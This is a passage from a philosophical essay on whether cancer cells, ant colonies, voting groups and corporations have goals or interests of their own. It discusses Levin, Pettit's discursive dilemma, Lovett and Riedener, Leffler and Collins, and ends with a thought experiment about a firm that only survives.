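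These experiments are good evidence that whether a cell forms a tumour depends partly on the electrical state of cells far away from it, but much weaker evidence that a cell has a self that grows and shrinks. Chernet and Levin themselves propose a chemical explanation, in which voltage affects the movement of butyrate, a substance that bacteria in the tadpole produce. Butyrate slows cell division by inhibiting an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, a review of research on frogs, summarises the same findings without mentioning goals.

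The language of goals may have helped Levin predict that restoring communication between cells would suppress cancer, but anyone who thinks that signals from healthy tissue restrain growth could have made the same prediction. As Levin says, researchers had known for decades that embryonic tissue can turn cancer cells into normal ones. Levin could reply that we should judge a way of describing cells by whether it leads to better predictions, but neither this prediction nor the results of his experiments depend on describing cells as having goals.

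The idea that cancer cells are cut off from their neighbours also needs qualifying. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* reports that a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions spread from the tumour into the surrounding tissue in all five cases tested. Levin could say that the signals still arrive but no longer have their usual effect. The boundary of a cell's self would then depend on how the cell responds to signals, which is harder to measure than whether it is connected.

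### Whose pursuit it is

Neither a healthy liver cell nor a cancerous one is aware of the body's goals, so lack of awareness cannot explain the difference between them. They differ because a healthy cell's activity helps maintain the body, while a cancer cell maintains only itself. By the standard of self-maintenance, a cancer cell's pursuit of food is as much its own as a bacterium's.

Ignorance of a goal does make its pursuit narrower. A cancer cell cannot take into account that its growth is destroying the body that feeds it. Similarly, yeast in a bottle of grape juice keeps producing alcohol until the alcohol kills it. But a self-defeating pursuit can still belong to the thing that pursues it, as it does when people run up debts.

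It is harder to say whose goals a healthy cell pursues. Levin answers that the cell works for itself, but that its self is the whole body. The cells in a tadpole's tail die as the tadpole becomes a frog, which benefits the frog but not the cells. If their "self" is the body, saying that they die selfishly only means that the body benefits. It seems clearer to say that a tail cell has a goal of its own, to maintain itself, and also a function in the body, as a heart does. That function serves the body even when it requires the cell to die.

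A later paper, Moreddu and Levin's *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025), comes closer to this description. They write that, from the cell's perspective, cancer is a liberation, because it frees the cell from "alien goals" such as building organs and dying for the sake of the body. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about selfishness, since the body's goals cannot be alien to a cell whose self is the body. Perhaps they become alien only once the self has shrunk, but then the cell has not escaped anything that was alien to it before. "Liberation" also suggests that the cell is better off, which does not follow from its having goals of its own.

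### How ants choose a nest

*Temnothorax* ants are so small that a whole colony can live in a hollow acorn or a crack in a rock. If something damages the nest, scouts look for another. *Migration control* describes what happens next. A scout that has found a suitable site goes back and leads a nestmate to it, in a slow procession of two called a tandem run, so that the follower learns the way. Ants at the new site assess how many nestmates are there. Once the number reaches a threshold, called a quorum, they stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, which is three times as fast.

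This procedure can pick the better of two nests even if no ant compares them. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a simple model in which each ant either accepts or rejects a nest reproduces the choices that colonies make. Suppose, for example, that 16 scouts visit a good nest, which three quarters of visitors accept, and another 16 visit a poor one, which one quarter accept. Then 12 ants accept the good nest and 4 accept the poor one. Each of these ants leads one nestmate to the nest she accepted, and the nestmate is as likely to accept it as the scouts were.

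| | Good nest | Poor nest |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts that accept | 12 | 4 |
| Followers that accept | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 5 |

Recruitment has increased the good nest's lead from 3:1 to more than 4:1. If the quorum is 15, ants start carrying nestmates only to the good nest, and the colony moves there. Most of the ants have seen only one of the two sites.

Colonies can also respond to a nest's average quality. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports experiments in which colonies could choose between a nest that was always mediocre and one that alternated between good and poor. Ants gathered more quickly in the mediocre nest when the alternating nest was good a quarter of the time, and more slowly when it was good half the time. When it was good three quarters of the time, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

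### More consistent than a single ant

Suppose an ant that prefers dark nests with narrow entrances has to choose between nest A, which is darker, and nest B, which has a narrower entrance. Adding a third nest that is like A but slightly worse should make no difference, since the ant has no reason to pick it. In people and many animals, though, such an option, which psychologists call a decoy, can make A more attractive. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier studies in which decoys affected the choices of single ants but not of colonies. Having too many options also impaired single ants' choices but not colonies'. Colonies were better than single ants at telling apart nests that differed only slightly, though single ants were better when the difference was large.

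Colonies and single ants also differ in speed. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* describes experiments in which single ants decided more slowly when they had two nests to choose from than when they had one, whereas colonies decided faster. A likely reason is that a scout in a colony typically assesses only one site, so she avoids the comparison that slows down a single ant. The test is therefore slightly unfair to the single ant, who has to do alone a job that ants normally share. But this sharing also suggests that a colony's consistency comes from how the ants interact rather than from any one ant's good judgement. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* supports this with a computer simulation in which an inferior third option changed the choices of some units, but not the whole group's preference between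 the other two.

Consistency alone doesn't show that the colony has a preference that none of its ants has, because a kitchen scale ranks bags of flour consistently without preferring any of them. One difference is that a colony's responses can depend on its own condition. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, found that colonies of another species leave the nest when the ground becomes too warm, and that larger colonies leave at a higher temperature. Their mathematical model explains this by how the ants excite and inhibit one another, without any ant having to know how big the colony is.

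A colony also depends on the results of its choices. It needs a sound nest to raise the workers that will look for the next one, whereas the scale is no worse off if it weighs the flour wrongly. On the accounts of self-maintenance discussed earlier, finding a nest is therefore one of the colony's own goals, although no ant represents it as the colony's.

It is less clear whether a good nest is good for the colony itself. A worker that dies defending the nest gains nothing from it, so if her behaviour has a function that must benefit something, the colony is a plausible beneficiary, but so are the queen and her offspring. Someone who doubts that water benefits a tree will also doubt that a nest benefits a colony, unless ants have feelings that somehow combine into a feeling of the colony's own.

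### A decision that every member opposes

People who make decisions together usually know much more about what their group is doing than ants do. Even so, the group can reach a judgement that none of them shares. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three employees who own a company together. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and each of them could bear the loss of pay. Their opinions are as follows:

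| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee rejects one of the three conditions, so all of them oppose giving up the pay rise. But they reject different conditions, so each condition has a two-to-one majority. If the group votes directly on the pay rise, it will keep the rise even though a majority supports each reason for giving it up. If it instead votes on the conditions and adopts the conclusion that follows from them, it will give up the rise against the wishes of all three.

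Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or ensure that its own views are consistent, but it cannot guarantee both. He and the philosopher Christian List proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it must accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike, and apply the same rule to every question, using only the members' answers to that question.

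Pettit argues that groups with a purpose have to care about consistency, since a company that accepts all the reasons for a policy but rejects the policy is hard to deal with. A group that puts consistency first can reach judgements that differ from its members'. He thinks this gives the group a mind of its own in a limited sense, though he does not believe in a collective consciousness.

Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, objects that members often have a reason to misreport their opinions. In the example, A might care more about the pay rise than about the group's recorded opinion. If A votes that the danger is not serious, only C votes that it is, and the group keeps the rise. The group's official view is then that the danger is minor, although two of its three members believe it is serious. Predicting this result requires knowing what A wanted and expected, so treating the company as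 a single agent does not help.

Evidence from courts also gives some reason for caution. A court sometimes reaches a decision through a premise that only a minority of its judges support. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a test of whether such premises have as much force in later cases as reasons that a majority supported. Equal force would have suggested that the court has a mind of its own, but the test found no such gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members. This does not refute Pettit's argument, since his employees' votes would still come out as they do if everyone was sincere, but it suggests that the dilemma may be less important in real institutions than in his example.

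The three employees know what their group has decided, but a group can also commit itself to something without anyone noticing. Suppose a housing cooperative votes in March not to raise its rents, in June to repair the roof, and in September not to borrow money, each time with a different majority. If it has no other source of income, these votes together commit it to spending its savings, even if nobody has proposed this or realised that it follows.

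The cooperative does not yet seem to have the goal of spending its savings, because the treasurer is still adding to them and no one is acting to spend them. The goal begins to guide behaviour only when a member works out what the votes imply. In this respect the cooperative depends on awareness more than the ant colony does, because the ants' interactions produce the colony's choice without any ant having to work it out.

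### Whether groups have interests of their own

Feinberg holds that interests consist of desires and that desires involve something like belief, which makes it natural to reduce a group's interests to those of its members. On this approach, a choir has an interest in a new piano only because its singers or its audience do. But if Pettit is right, a group may have something close to beliefs and desires that no member has. Feinberg's belief requirement would then no longer clearly rule out the group having interests of its own. To keep the reduction, one would have to add that the group cannot feel anything, or deny that its judgements are really beliefs.

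Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, examine a similar attempt to reduce what we owe to groups to what we owe to individual people. Suppose an orphanage gave a woman a happy childhood and is now short of money. She seems to owe something to the orphanage as it is now, and not only gratitude to the people who looked after her. Those people may all have left, and they may have done no more than their jobs required. Buying them flowers would also not seem to settle her debt.

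Lovett and Riedener nevertheless deny that organisations have any moral status. On their alternative, the Group Interest View, people have an interest in taking part in successful group action, if they do so willingly. The woman helps to satisfy this interest of the orphanage's present staff if she gives money to the orphanage, but not if she gives the staff flowers. Breaking a promise to a university wrongs its present members for a similar reason, since it is harder for the university to act when it cannot rely on what people have told it. A bank has no claim to a vote. Lovett and Riedener say that it has "interests" only in the sense that plants have an interest in good light, which is not the sense that matters to moral claims.

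This is a good explanation of why people feel obligations to organisations. But Lovett and Riedener assume from the start that organisations have no welfare, so the explanation is not an independent argument for that view. They base the assumption on the claims that organisations are not conscious and that welfare requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would reject the second claim. Biocentrists would object that the comparison with plants does not settle the question, since they think light really is good for a plant.

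List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives a tentative argument for the first claim. He relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts process information as a unified whole. The neurons in a person's brain affect one another constantly and in great detail, while the members of a firm exchange emails and attend meetings, so a firm may be too loosely connected to have experiences. List is replying to Eric Schwitzgebel, who argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. List's argument is only as strong as the case for integrated information theory, which is controversial. But even without the theory, it's hard to point to anything a firm does that experiences would help explain.

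In *Zombies Incorporated*, the philosopher Olof Leffler compares corporations with philosophical zombies, which have no experiences. He imagines a president who has to settle a wage dispute between workers and the companies that employ them, where either outcome would satisfy the two sides' desires equally and have no other important effects. Leffler thinks the president should obviously side with the workers. He also thinks a court may close down a coal company for polluting heavily and spreading false claims about the climate, but that it would be monstrous to kill a driver who did the same amount of damage. He concludes that corporations are not agents of the same kind as people, and that the best explanation is that they have no experiences.

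The examples suggest that corporations matter less than people, but they do not show that nothing is good or bad for a corporation. If a corporation had a small interest, the workers' interests would still outweigh it. Leffler's view allows for such an interest. He distinguishes respectable beings, whose status limits what we may do to them for our own purposes, from things that are at most notable, which we should take into account but may treat largely as our interests require. He thinks corporations are notable at best. An old tree or a pyramid might also be notable in this sense, so a corporation could be notable even if it had no welfare.

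Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, agrees that only beings with feelings have fundamental rights, but argues that groups can have feelings through their members. For example, when a university falls in the international rankings, a lecturer who privately does not care may still feel humiliated as a member of staff, because the university's culture expects it and she is taking the university's point of view. Collins holds that this humiliation belongs to the university. The feeling occurs in the lecturer, but the concern with rankings that makes it humiliation comes from the university. A member's ordinary hunger does not belong to the group in this way, because people do not feel hunger as part of their role.

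Collins thinks such emotions could give groups a few rights, such as a right not to be humiliated for no reason. They would not give groups a right to vote, which she thinks depends on things like human dignity. She also allows that the rights of individuals may always take priority over those of groups.

A critic can accept that the university explains why the lecturer feels humiliated and still ask who suffers, since any sleep she loses over it is her own. Collins answers that the humiliation is bad for her only as a part of the university, not as a private person. This distinguishes two roles, but it is much less clear that there are two beings for whom something can be bad. A mother may be anxious only because of her role as a parent, yet her anxiety is still bad for her and not for the family as a separate subject.

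Leffler's own objection to Collins is weaker. He argues that if corporations felt emotions through people, punishing a corporation harshly would matter as much as punishing a person harshly, and it plainly does not. But a firm's humiliation might matter very little because it is brief or mild, or because few members feel it, so a firm could have feelings even if it is permissible to close it.

### A firm that only survives

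Suppose a company founded to make camera film has closed its factory because hardly anyone buys film any more, but its rules still require its officers to keep it in existence. One clerk renews its registrations, a second manages its investments, and a third finds a replacement whenever somebody leaves. Each follows the instructions for one job, and none of them has ever thought about what the jobs achieve together. All the shares belong to a foundation whose only task is to hold them, so nobody receives any profits.

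The company behaves as if survival were its goal. When its investments fall, it moves to a cheaper office, and when a clerk resigns, it hires another. As in an ant colony, no member is aware of the goal. The founders wrote the rules, but they are dead, and the company would carry on no matter what they had come to think of it.

It is less certain that the company is enough of a unit for the goal to be its own. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) starts from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's requirement that a system must be a distinct individual before it can be an agent. The company does maintain a kind of boundary, since it determines who works for it. But an ant colony raises its own workers, whereas the company recruits people who already exist and sustains only a set of roles and rules.

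Suppose a court closes the company and all three clerks immediately find equally good jobs. If a group's interests are just those of its members, nothing bad has happened to anyone. Leffler would presumably agree that the court may do this, even if the company deserved some notice as a relic of its industry. On the Group Interest View, it matters whether the clerks were willingly taking part in something successful, and people can hardly endorse something they don't know they are taking part in. If the clerks found out and became proud of keeping the old company alive, they might have a claim against its closure, but the claim would be theirs, not the company's.

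On Collins's view, the answer depends on what the clerks feel at work. If their roles involve no feelings about the company closing, the company has none either. But suppose a new manager builds a culture in which staff are expected to dread the company's end, and they come to dread it while at work. The company would then dread its own end, and it might gain a right not to be frightened needlessly. Collins could say that this right would be slight and easily outweighed by the rights of individuals. It still seems strange that a company could acquire a right by training its staff to be afraid, particularly when the obvious remedy would be to stop frightening them.

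If Basl's account extends to organisations as it does to corkscrews, it would give the company interests without any of these feelings, because the founders designed the company to last. He would add that such interests have no moral weight. Someone who thinks drought is bad for a tree might also say closure is bad for the company. But the case for the tree is stronger, since a tree grows its own roots and leaves and they die with it, whereas the clerks had lives before they joined the company and will still have them after it closes.
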